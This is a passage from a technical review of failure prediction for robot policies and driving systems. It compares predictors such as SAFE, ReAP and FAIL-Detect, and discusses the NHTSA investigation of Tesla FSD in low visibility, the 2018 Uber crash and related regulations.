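A label for the whole run also teaches the predictor something false about the run's early steps. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park and colleagues found that OpenVLA's failed runs went wrong on average 40% of the way through. Labelling every step of those runs as a failure therefore mislabels about two-fifths of them. They avoided this by comparing only the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one:

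loss = max(0, m − highest score in failed run + highest score in successful run).

With a margin m of 1, peaks of 0.7 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.6. Training lowers the loss by pushing the peaks apart, without anyone having to mark the step where the robot made its mistake. Another part of the loss treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. For OpenVLA, the sharpest rise came 42% of the way through on average. The 40% figure came from running GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, on the videos. Four human raters accepted its choices in 91% of their ratings.

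Park and colleagues' change to the training raised balanced accuracy by 19 percentage points for both OpenVLA and π0, compared with labelling every step. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger a warning and the share of successful runs that do not.

| Policy and tasks | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 0.85 | 0.83 |
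| π0, simulated household tasks | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, a different simulated set | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| π0.5, real arm moving cubes | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, real arm with kitchen objects | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The real-arm results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. In each group, the new task was one of four similar ones, such as putting a yellow cube or a green cube into a container, and it was tested in only 40 runs.

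On the simulated household tasks, the alarms came before the failure began by an average of 2% to 8% of the run's length, which would be 0.4 to 1.6 seconds in a 20-second run. These averages cover only the failures the predictor caught. SAFE's running total was late in three of the same four tests, in one case by 27% of the run.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) aims to give the robot more time by forecasting the result of a movement before the robot makes it. One network, the detector, turns the current camera images into a short list of numbers and a risk score. A second network uses that list and the policy's proposed movements to predict what the list will be after those movements. The detector's scoring step then computes a risk score for the predicted list. Suppose an arm is about to release a mug over the edge of a shelf. The current image may look normal, but the predicted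 list should already resemble lists from failed runs. The robot gets a warning if either score crosses its own threshold.

The forecast seems to add less than its role in the design suggests. For OpenVLA it covers a single control step. The forecasting score alone had almost the same accuracy as the detector alone, and looking 30 steps ahead instead of 10 made the results for π0 slightly worse. The training labels mattered more. Liu and colleagues gave the steps of a failed run a target that rises evenly from 0 to 1, and the steps of a successful run a target of 0. On OpenVLA, the detector raised its alarm on average 45% of the way through a failed run with this rising target, compared with 95% when every step of a failed run had a target of 1. Both averages count a missed failure as 100%.

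Because ReAP uses camera images and proposed movements instead of the policy's internal features, engineers can move it from one policy to another. After training on OpenVLA's runs, it did nearly as well on π0 as a version trained on π0's runs. It lost more accuracy when it was trained on π0's runs and used on OpenVLA.

### Learning from successful runs alone

FAIL-Detect, the method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, warns when a run departs from the successful runs it was trained on. Xu and colleagues compared several scores, and logpZO worked best most often. It uses a network trained to transform observations from successful runs into random noise clustered around zero. Unfamiliar observations land farther from zero than familiar ones, so the score is the squared distance from zero.

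Another score, random network distillation (RND), uses two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy its outputs on data from successful runs:

score = |random network's output − copy's output|².

The copy is accurate on the kind of data it has practised on. Elsewhere the two outputs drift apart, and the score rises.

Xu and colleagues tested policies that each performed one task, not general-purpose robots. Four tasks were simulated and two were real, with a two-armed robot folding a towel or wiping up a spill. The best score in simulation had an average balanced accuracy of about 76%, and the best score on the real robot averaged about 74%. A team that had to choose one score in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

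The best scores usually raised the alarm before an average successful run would have finished. This is a low bar, because a simple timer could detect that a run has lasted longer than successful ones do.

The towel and spill tests also show the main weakness of success-only predictors. The researchers started some runs with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar blue spatula on the table, and others with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With thresholds set under the original conditions, most methods flagged too many runs, and some flagged almost every successful run as a failure. Xu and colleagues argued that many of these successes were slow or jerky and might deserve to count as failures. That may be fair for jerky runs, but a cleaning robot would be of little use if it stopped whenever the towel was green.

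Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but a robot has to collect those runs without a reliable monitor. The original thresholds did still work well when the researchers moved a simulated camera up by 10 centimetres in the middle of a run.

One way to tolerate harmless novelty is to check whether it affects the robot's plans. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer et al., 2025) introduced a predictor called FIPER, which, as Liu and colleagues describe it, combines the novelty of the observation with the policy's uncertainty about what to do. An unfamiliar towel is less worrying if the policy's plans are still similar than if they vary widely. This check is slow because the policy has to produce many plans at every decision. In their test with 32 plans, FIPER took 225 milliseconds per decision, while the policy alone took 67.

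Sentinel, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2024, also needs no failure data. One part of it, called STAC, checks whether successive plans agree. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries out 8, and then plans another 16. The last 8 movements of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one cover the same moments. STAC samples many versions of each plan and measures the statistical distance between the two sets over the shared moments. The distance is large if, for example, most of the old plans would move the gripper to the left of a cup and most of the new ones would move it to the right. STAC adds up these distances during a run and issues a warning when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

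STAC can miss a failure if the robot's plans remain consistent. For example, an arm that has closed its gripper on nothing may still move steadily to a plate, producing plans that agree perfectly with one another. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to check whether the task is progressing.

Other researchers have tested STAC without this second part of Sentinel. Xu and colleagues found that it had the best accuracy in 4 of 16 simulated comparisons, but that its alarms usually came after an average successful run would have ended. Sampling 256 plans took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. Gu and colleagues sampled only 10 plans. On new tasks, STAC's AUC was 0.85 for π0-FAST, the highest of any method they tried there, but 0.48 for π0 on the same benchmark, so how well agreement between plans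 predicts failure evidently depends on the policy.

Results for vision-language models as judges are mixed too. Park and colleagues used one with eight billion parameters to judge at each step whether the robot was failing. It took 2.3 seconds per answer and had a balanced accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.84 for their own predictor. A single "yes" in a run counted as an alarm, so one wrong answer could cause a false alarm. Liu and colleagues had more success with RoboMeter, a model pretrained on a large collection of robot recordings to estimate progress. After they trained it further on their runs, its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 0.739, almost the same as the 0.744 of ReAP's detector. It took 109 milliseconds per estimate, about eleven times as long as ReAP's detector.

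### Comparing the two approaches on the same runs

Figures from separate papers can't settle the dispute. On new tasks with OpenVLA, SAFE's running total had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 in Park and colleagues' test and 0.65 in Liu and colleagues' test. Both tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, but they differed in their training labels, thresholds and held-back tasks.

The comparisons in *SAFE* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also do not show whether a predictor needs failure data, only which method makes better use of it. Both papers adapted RND and logpZO to use this data by training one copy of each on successful runs and another on failed runs, then subtracting the scores.

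Liu and colleagues came closer to a fair test. They trained RND and logpZO only on successful runs and SAFE on both successful and failed runs, giving all three the same internal features from each policy. The table shows the share of failed runs in which each predictor raised an alarm, then the share of successful runs in which it did. These shares are calculated from the published balanced accuracy, time-weighted accuracy and average alarm time. FIPER was also trained only on successful runs, and "SAFE" refers to the version that uses a running total.

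| Policy | RND | logpZO | FIPER | SAFE | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67% / 24% | 30% / 24% | 69% / 7% | 49% / 12% | 81% / 27% |
| π0 | 84% / 9% | 84% / 12% | 85% / 12% | 84% / 11% | 78% / 5% |
| π0.5 | 50% / 3% | 70% / 15% | 85% / 22% | 55% / 22% | 86% / 29% |
| Fast-WAM | 49% / 32% | 26% / 14% | 52% / 33% | 30% / 18% | 66% / 11% |

Failure examples gave SAFE no clear advantage. RND had higher balanced accuracy than SAFE with all four policies, although the difference was tiny for π0. A success-only predictor had the highest balanced accuracy of all the methods with three of the four policies, and ReAP came first only with Fast-WAM.

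The comparison is not quite fair to SAFE, because Liu and colleagues trained it with their rising target instead of its original labels. This made its alarms earlier but less accurate. With the original labels, its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA would have been 0.80 instead of 0.69, ahead of RND's 0.72, but its alarms would have come, on average, more than 90% of the way through a failed run.

ReAP had the highest time-weighted accuracy with every policy, and its designers treat this measure as the most important. It gives more credit for earlier warnings of a failure and deducts credit for false alarms. A predictor that never warns scores 0.5, as does one that warns at the start of every run. ReAP scored between 0.65 and 0.78, and the best alternative for each policy scored between 0.58 and 0.76.

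Part of ReAP's lead comes from warning more often. It has two thresholds, each with the same limit on false alarms, and it flags a run that crosses either one, so the combined false alarm rate can reach twice the limit. The limits in this test averaged 15%, and with OpenVLA and π0.5 the combined rate came close to 30%. With π0 and Fast-WAM, however, ReAP had fewer false alarms than RND, logpZO, FIPER and SAFE's running total, so something else explains its lead there, possibly the failure examples, the camera images, the forecast or the rising target. To isolate the value of the failure examples, the researchers would have to train a predictor on the same image features using only successful runs.

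An early alarm can also be a false alarm that happened to come before a failure. Diff-DAgger, which measures the policy's uncertainty, caught 99% of π0's failures, on average well before they began, but it also raised an alarm in about 93% of the successful runs.

The differences almost disappeared when Liu and colleagues, using OpenVLA, trained the predictors on seven of the household tasks and tested them on the other three.

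| Predictor | Failure examples in training | Balanced accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReAP | yes | 0.68 |
| RND | no | 0.66 |
| SAFE, running total | yes | 0.65 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | yes | 0.63 |
| FIPER | no | 0.60 |
| logpZO | no | 0.59 |

ReAP's result varied by about 0.07 between repetitions, so its lead of 0.02 is weak evidence that it is better. The researchers also set the thresholds for all six predictors from successful runs of the new tasks, which a robot would not have on its first attempt at a task.

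The real-robot tests are too small to separate the approaches. ReAP had the best or equal best balanced accuracy when a two-armed robot folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. But FIPER tied with ReAP on the cubes, and ReAP beat logpZO on the plates by only 0.90 to 0.89. The plate test had 40 runs and a 75% success rate, so about 10 runs failed, and catching one more failure would raise balanced accuracy by 0.05.

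ReAP's results suggest that failure examples can improve a predictor's signal, but simply adding them is not enough. It is harder to judge whether they also limit a predictor to the kinds of failure it has seen, because all three papers that trained on failures held out whole tasks for testing rather than kinds of failure. Dropping a moka pot looks much like dropping a soup can, so a new task may not involve a new kind of failure. A better experiment would train a predictor on dropped objects and test it on collisions, or train it in ordinary light and test it in glare. The claim that predictors trained only on successes catch unknown failures better also needs this test, since it rests mostly on reasoning for now. There is more direct evidence that these predictors give warnings about harmless novelty, such as a green towel.

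Setting thresholds from successful runs leaves the miss rate unknown, so even a team that trains without failures needs some failed runs for testing. For a new robot, it makes sense to start with a predictor trained only on successes, save the failures that happen in use, and train on them once there are enough. A policy that fails on half of its runs will produce enough within days, but a very reliable one may never do so.

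### After the warning

A robot arm can usually stop, open its gripper and try again, or wait for a person. But the main experiments on FAIL-Detect, SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and ReAP measured alarms but not recoveries. On the real two-armed robot, Liu and colleagues recorded each alarm and let the run continue, so that they could compare every predictor on identical runs. This method doesn't show whether stopping, retrying, replanning or calling a person would have raised the success rate.

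In one experiment by Park and colleagues, a failure score changed what the robot did, although it didn't trigger a warning. At each decision, π0 generated several movement sequences, and the simulated robot carried out the one with the lowest predicted risk. The success rate on LIBERO-10 rose from 83.4% to 87.4%, which is about a quarter fewer failures. If each figure came from 500 runs, which would fit both percentages exactly, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Avoiding unusual sequences might also have helped by itself, and the experiment had no control that picked the most typical sequence without using the failure score.

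Simple arithmetic shows what a retry could achieve. Suppose a policy succeeds on a share p of its runs. Its predictor raises an alarm in a share d of the failures and a share f of the successes, and after an alarm the robot starts again, once, with the same chance of success as before. The new success rate is

p(1 − f) + p[pf + (1 − p)d] = p + p(1 − p)(d − f).

If the alarms are random, the share of failing runs they flag (d) equals the share of successful runs they flag (f), and retrying gains nothing. ReAP's figures for OpenVLA are d = 0.81 and f = 0.27. At those rates, a policy's success rate would rise from 50% to about 64%. The robot would restart 54 of every 100 runs, and 41 of those restarts would be justified. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time would improve only to about 97.6%, and only 4 of its 30 restarts per 100 runs would be justified. If a person had to attend each restart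 of that second policy, most of the visits would be unnecessary.

This calculation assumes that the robot can undo the failure, which is true of a missed grasp but not of a broken plate. It also assumes that the new attempt is independent of the old one, which is doubtful after a perception failure. A policy that misjudged a cup because of glare will probably misjudge it again from the same position. The robot would do better to move its camera before trying again, as the forest drone did by flying sideways.

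## Failure prediction in road vehicles

A car at speed can rarely recover from a mistake by trying again, as a robot arm often can, so its failure predictor has to warn early enough for the car to slow down or for a driver to take over. Researchers have used driving data to predict which objects a detector misses and when a person would have to take control. Nearly all of their tests use recordings, where a warning cannot change what happens next, so the tests can show that a predictor recognises failures but not that it prevents crashes.

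### Predicting missed objects

A missed object is harder to flag than a misclassified one, because the detector may produce no output to which a confidence score could apply. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, therefore used the detector's internal feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where the network responds to a pattern. When the detector missed a traffic sign, these maps usually still showed a response where the sign stood.

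Rahman and colleagues' predictor finds image regions with strong feature responses where the detector has reported no traffic sign. For each region, it takes the highest value in each of 4,640 feature channels, and a small classifier uses these values to estimate whether the region contains a missed sign. They trained the predictor on Belgian road images and tested it on other Belgian images and on German ones.

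With the threshold set to catch 80% of missed signs, 90% of the predictor's warnings on ordinary Belgian images were correct. For a classifier that used only the image patches the detector had rejected, an approach modelled partly on ALERT, the figure was 49%. On German images, 91% of the predictor's warnings were correct.

In simulated fog, precision on the Belgian images fell to 76.5%. This drop understates how much fog hurt failure prediction, because the detector missed about 60% of signs in fog, compared with 25% in ordinary images, and more misses make high precision easier to reach. If each missed sign counts once, the figures imply about 50 false alarms over the 1,850 ordinary images and about 320 over the foggy ones. Precision would probably be lower on the road, because a car films long stretches without signs, whereas the test images averaged more than one each. The recall figure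 is probably too high as well, because it seems to leave out signs to which the network did not respond at all.

Engineers could instead lower the detector's own threshold. Rahman and colleagues found that in fog or rain, the detector would have had to accept every candidate it generated to reduce its misses to the usual level. Their predictor flags a miss in the current image, so it gives no advance warning. They wanted the detector to look again after an alarm, and the car to request human help if the alarms kept increasing.

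Over several papers, Yatbaz and colleagues have developed ways to monitor a detector's internal activations, first for cameras and then for laser scanners. The latest, *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), monitors CenterPoint, a network that finds road users in laser scans. It summarises each channel of two internal layers by its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network uses these summaries from four successive scans, which span 1.5 seconds, to estimate the probability that CenterPoint is missing something.

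A scan counted as an error if a road user was in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car and CenterPoint detected no matching object within 3 metres of that road user. The corridor excludes many misses that could not affect the car, though a missed car parked at the kerb may still count. The test covered 6,019 scans from 150 recorded scenes, and 15% of the scans were errors.

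The predictor had an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used a single scan. CenterPoint's own highest confidence score did worse than chance, at 0.436, probably because crowded scenes contain both more objects to miss and more that are easy to detect. The table shows the false alarm rates that Yatbaz and colleagues reported at several recall levels. The other two columns follow from those rates and the 15% share of errors.

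| Errors caught | False alarms, share of good scans | Scans with a warning | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 28% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 55% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 68% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 79% | 18% |

Random warnings would be right 15% of the time, so a car that had to catch 95% of the errors would gain little from this predictor. Yatbaz and colleagues accept this and recommend using the predictor as one signal among several.

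Yatbaz and colleagues also trained versions of the predictor to predict errors up to 2.5 seconds ahead. With three internal layers, the AUC fell only from 0.692 for the current scan to 0.668 at 2.5 seconds. These scores don't show how much warning the predictor gives, because they include errors that have already begun. If CenterPoint is missing a van now, it may still be missing it two seconds later, and the score counts this as a correct prediction. To measure warning time, they would have to score only the start of each error, which they plan to do next.

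Results for camera detectors look better. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combined features from four internal layers and learned how much weight to give each. Its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 across two detectors and two sets of driving images, and in every combination it beat two methods that used only the last layer.

The highest of these figures comes from a test in which an unusually large share of the images contained errors. On the KITTI recordings, one of the last-layer methods caught 94% of the images in which a detector called DETR had missed something, and its published scores imply that about 96% of its warnings were right. With an AUC of 0.89, this is possible only if DETR missed at least one object in more than half of the images. So many errors inflate the share of warnings that are right, and there were so many partly because the test counted any missed object, however far away.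 Keser and Knoll's method had a higher AUC in this test, but at its chosen threshold it overlooked 21% of the errors, compared with 6% for the simpler last-layer method.

### Predicting when a person should take over

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) predicted the failures of a complete driving model. The model took in camera images and the car's recent speed and steering, and output a new speed and steering angle. A failure was an output that differed too much from what the human driver had done, for example by 5 km/h or 10 degrees at the steering wheel. A second network learned to predict whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds.

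They divided about 150,000 recorded sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts, one to train the driving model, one to train the failure predictor and one for testing. Training the two on separate data avoids the bias in the GA-Net experiment described earlier, where the predictor learned from images on which the perception network had already trained.

Hecker and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a person drove during the quarter of the time that the predictor rated most hazardous. They reported a "safety gain" of 153.7% over handing control to a person at regular intervals. If this gain compares the failures that remain, about 30% would remain with the predictor and 75% with regular handovers. With the strictest definition of failure, 2 km/h or 5 degrees, about 63% would remain with the predictor. The gain cannot compare failures avoided, because the 349.9% gain reported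 for 40% manual driving would then mean avoiding more failures than there were.

Nobody took over from the driving model in this test, and departing from the human driver's choice is not always dangerous. The model had no route to follow, so it could "fail" at a junction because its input did not include the driver's intended turn. The two-second window starts at the present moment, so some correct warnings come with no notice. Even the full two seconds is much shorter than the 15 seconds a driver may need to resume control.

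In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, working with BMW, trained a network on recordings from the seconds before test drivers took control. In later work with about 2,500 such takeovers, they reported more than 85% accuracy up to seven seconds ahead. This is the longest notice in any of these driving studies, and a car at 30 metres per second could brake to a halt in that time. Again, the false alarm rate can't be worked out from accuracy alone. If 15% of ordinary seven-second stretches triggered a warning, the driver would get about 77 false alarms an hour.

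Takeovers are also inconsistent labels. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes passive disengagements, which the car starts after detecting a problem, from active ones, where the driver steps in although the car has detected nothing. A predictor trained on passive disengagements partly learns to imitate the car's existing monitor. Active disengagements can reveal failures that this monitor missed, but they depend on how cautious the driver is. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla drivers described taking over before a manoeuvre because they did not want to find out whether the car could manage it.

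An accurate warning does not ensure a good takeover either. *DeepTake* (2020) describes a model that predicts the driver's behaviour instead of the car's failure, using data from the vehicle, wearable sensors and a questionnaire. It classified how quickly drivers would take over with 93% accuracy and how well they would do so with 83% accuracy. A car could combine such a model with a failure predictor to warn an inattentive driver earlier, but the earlier warnings would be based on less certain predictions.

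### Tesla's degradation detection

The main case from public roads is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to intervene. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced degradation detection, a failure predictor meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver, who serves as the fallback.

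The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD system in October 2024, after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes as often the last step before a recall. NHTSA set out its findings in two summaries, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The initial investigation covered about 2.4 million cars, and NHTSA estimates that the engineering analysis covers 3,203,754.

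The summaries list nine crashes. In the only fatal one, in November 2023, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar conditions, with no warning or one that came too late. In each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

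Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, and nine crashes are too few to reliably estimate the share it might affect. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from 7% to 70%.

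The cars' existing protection had failed in all nine crashes, so they are not a random sample. Testing the update on them can reveal failures that only the update would catch, but not failures that only the original version would catch. Tesla also knew about at least one of the crashes before it developed the update, so the test does not show how the update would handle unfamiliar cases. NHTSA is concerned about both versions, and in March 2026 it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

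Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. The gaps also matter for the failure predictor, because a company that cannot find all the failures its predictor missed cannot train on the ones it hasn't found or calculate how many the predictor misses.

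On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asks how much time passes

- between an obscured view and the system's recognition of it,
- between recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage,
- between first detection and any alert to the driver, and
- between the alert and disengagement.

For each crash, NHTSA also asks how long before impact the last visibility alert came. The answers would show whether the drivers had time to act on the warning. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds before impact, even if the car handed over control just before it.

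In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had studied the effect on drivers' ability to respond. The change would make false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking away may not notice a silent yellow message.

The regulator also asked for the number of training examples with fog, glare and airborne dust, the warning thresholds, and the counts of correct warnings, false alarms and missed failures for both versions. It requested details of changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any resulting increase in missed failures. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August and do not appear to be public. No recall had been reported by mid-October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under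 way.

Tesla says that FSD is a driver-assistance system and that the driver remains responsible. It states in a website footnote, which NHTSA cites, that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Tesla also claimed on an April 2025 earnings call that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Jalopnik reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the removal of radar by arguing that it had added more noise than useful information and that people also drive by sight.

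The argument against radar has some merit, since a second sensor can raise false alarms and the car has to decide which sensor to trust. But a working radar could detect a vehicle that glare hides from a camera. The photon-counting claim would be strong evidence if Tesla published tests that supported it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for such tests and for material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

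The argument that the driver is responsible is weaker when the driver does not know that the system has reached its limits. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes did not know. It also asked Tesla to justify public statements such as Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when fog hides the road.

The case still does not show how good degradation detection is overall, because the published documents include crashes but not the warnings that worked. If the nine known crashes were the only misses, the system would have caught 99.9% of 10,000 dangerous camera impairments, but only half of 18. The documents also don't include a false alarm rate or explain how Tesla trained the system, so it is unclear whether the problem was too few examples of glare, a threshold set too high, or something else.

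### The Uber crash of 2018

A different weakness appeared in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board described the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second and first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It then reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not predict that she was crossing in front of it. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

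The changing classifications were a sign that perception was failing. A simple failure predictor could have counted the changes and slowed the car while it still had room to stop. At the braking rate used earlier, 6 metres per second squared, the car needed about 33 metres to stop, so braking two seconds before impact would have been enough. Whether such a rule would be practical depends on how often classifications change harmlessly, for example when a distant shape turns out to be a parked van.

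But a warning alone would not have been enough, because Uber had restricted the car's response to hazards. To avoid sudden braking on false alarms, the software waited one second after detecting an emergency before it reacted. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the safety operator had been looking at her phone. If the car had braked at 6 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit Herzberg, but at about 11 metres per second instead of more than 17.

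In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's software recognised the problem too late or not at all. Uber's car had evidence for several seconds that something was wrong, but it was not designed to drive more cautiously as a result, and its emergency response came too late.

### What the rules require

United Nations vehicle regulations, which many countries apply but the United States does not, require some systems to detect their own limits. Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, where the driver may stop watching the road while the system is active. The car must detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and respond, for example by slowing down or handing back control. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a manoeuvre to stop safely. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds before starting this manoeuvre and keep driving safely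 in the meantime.

Regulation No. 171 covers driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision, the category closest to FSD. It requires manufacturers to describe the system's limits, and it requires the system to tell the driver when it detects that it has reached them. Both regulations require some form of failure detection, but neither limits the share of failures that it may miss. A manufacturer can therefore have a monitor that works in the approval tests without publishing how many failures it misses on the road.

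In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate suspected defects once the cars are on the road, as in the Tesla investigation. Such an investigation can force a company to disclose data that an approval test would not produce, but only after enough crashes to attract attention.

### What evidence of prevention would look like

The most convincing test would compare cars with and without an active failure predictor. A manufacturer could activate the predictor in a randomly chosen half of its cars first and in the rest some months later. Until then, the predictor would run silently in the second group, recording when it would have warned. Researchers could then compare the two groups' crashes in poor visibility and use the silent recordings to find out how often trouble followed when the predictor would have warned.

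A comparison of crashes with and without failure warnings would have to count all crashes in the conditions that trigger the warnings, not only crashes with the automated system engaged. If the warnings lead drivers to switch the system off in fog and drive themselves, crashes with the system engaged will fall, even if the drivers have just as many crashes on their own. The comparison should also include crashes caused by false alarms.

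Such a trial needs a large fleet. If cars without warnings have one crash in poor visibility per 10 million miles, and the warnings prevent half of these, researchers would need about 460 million miles in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A large manufacturer could run this trial, but a university could not. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla claimed that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day. That figure includes manual driving, and NHTSA has asked for the mileage in each driving mode.

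Withholding a warning that might save a life raises an ethical objection. The objection is weaker when a manufacturer already releases an update in stages, because some cars have to wait anyway. Randomly choosing which cars get the update first would take little extra effort and make the results far easier to interpret.

The published documents in the Tesla case contain no comparison of this kind. In July, NHTSA was still asking how much Tesla expected each change to reduce crashes and how much it had reduced them. It is unclear whether any other manufacturer, regulator or insurer has published such figures for a failure predictor. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have compared liability claims involving Waymo's driverless cars with those involving human drivers, but that comparison covers the whole driving system, so it cannot isolate the effect of one monitor.

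Broad safety statistics have the same limitation, and their quality is disputed. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and wrote that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete figures. The office also criticised gaps in NHTSA's own data. In September, Tesla began releasing a feature that can take control from a human driver when a collision is imminent. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026) notes that Tesla has not published how often it expects the feature to intervene or how it will handle false alarms.
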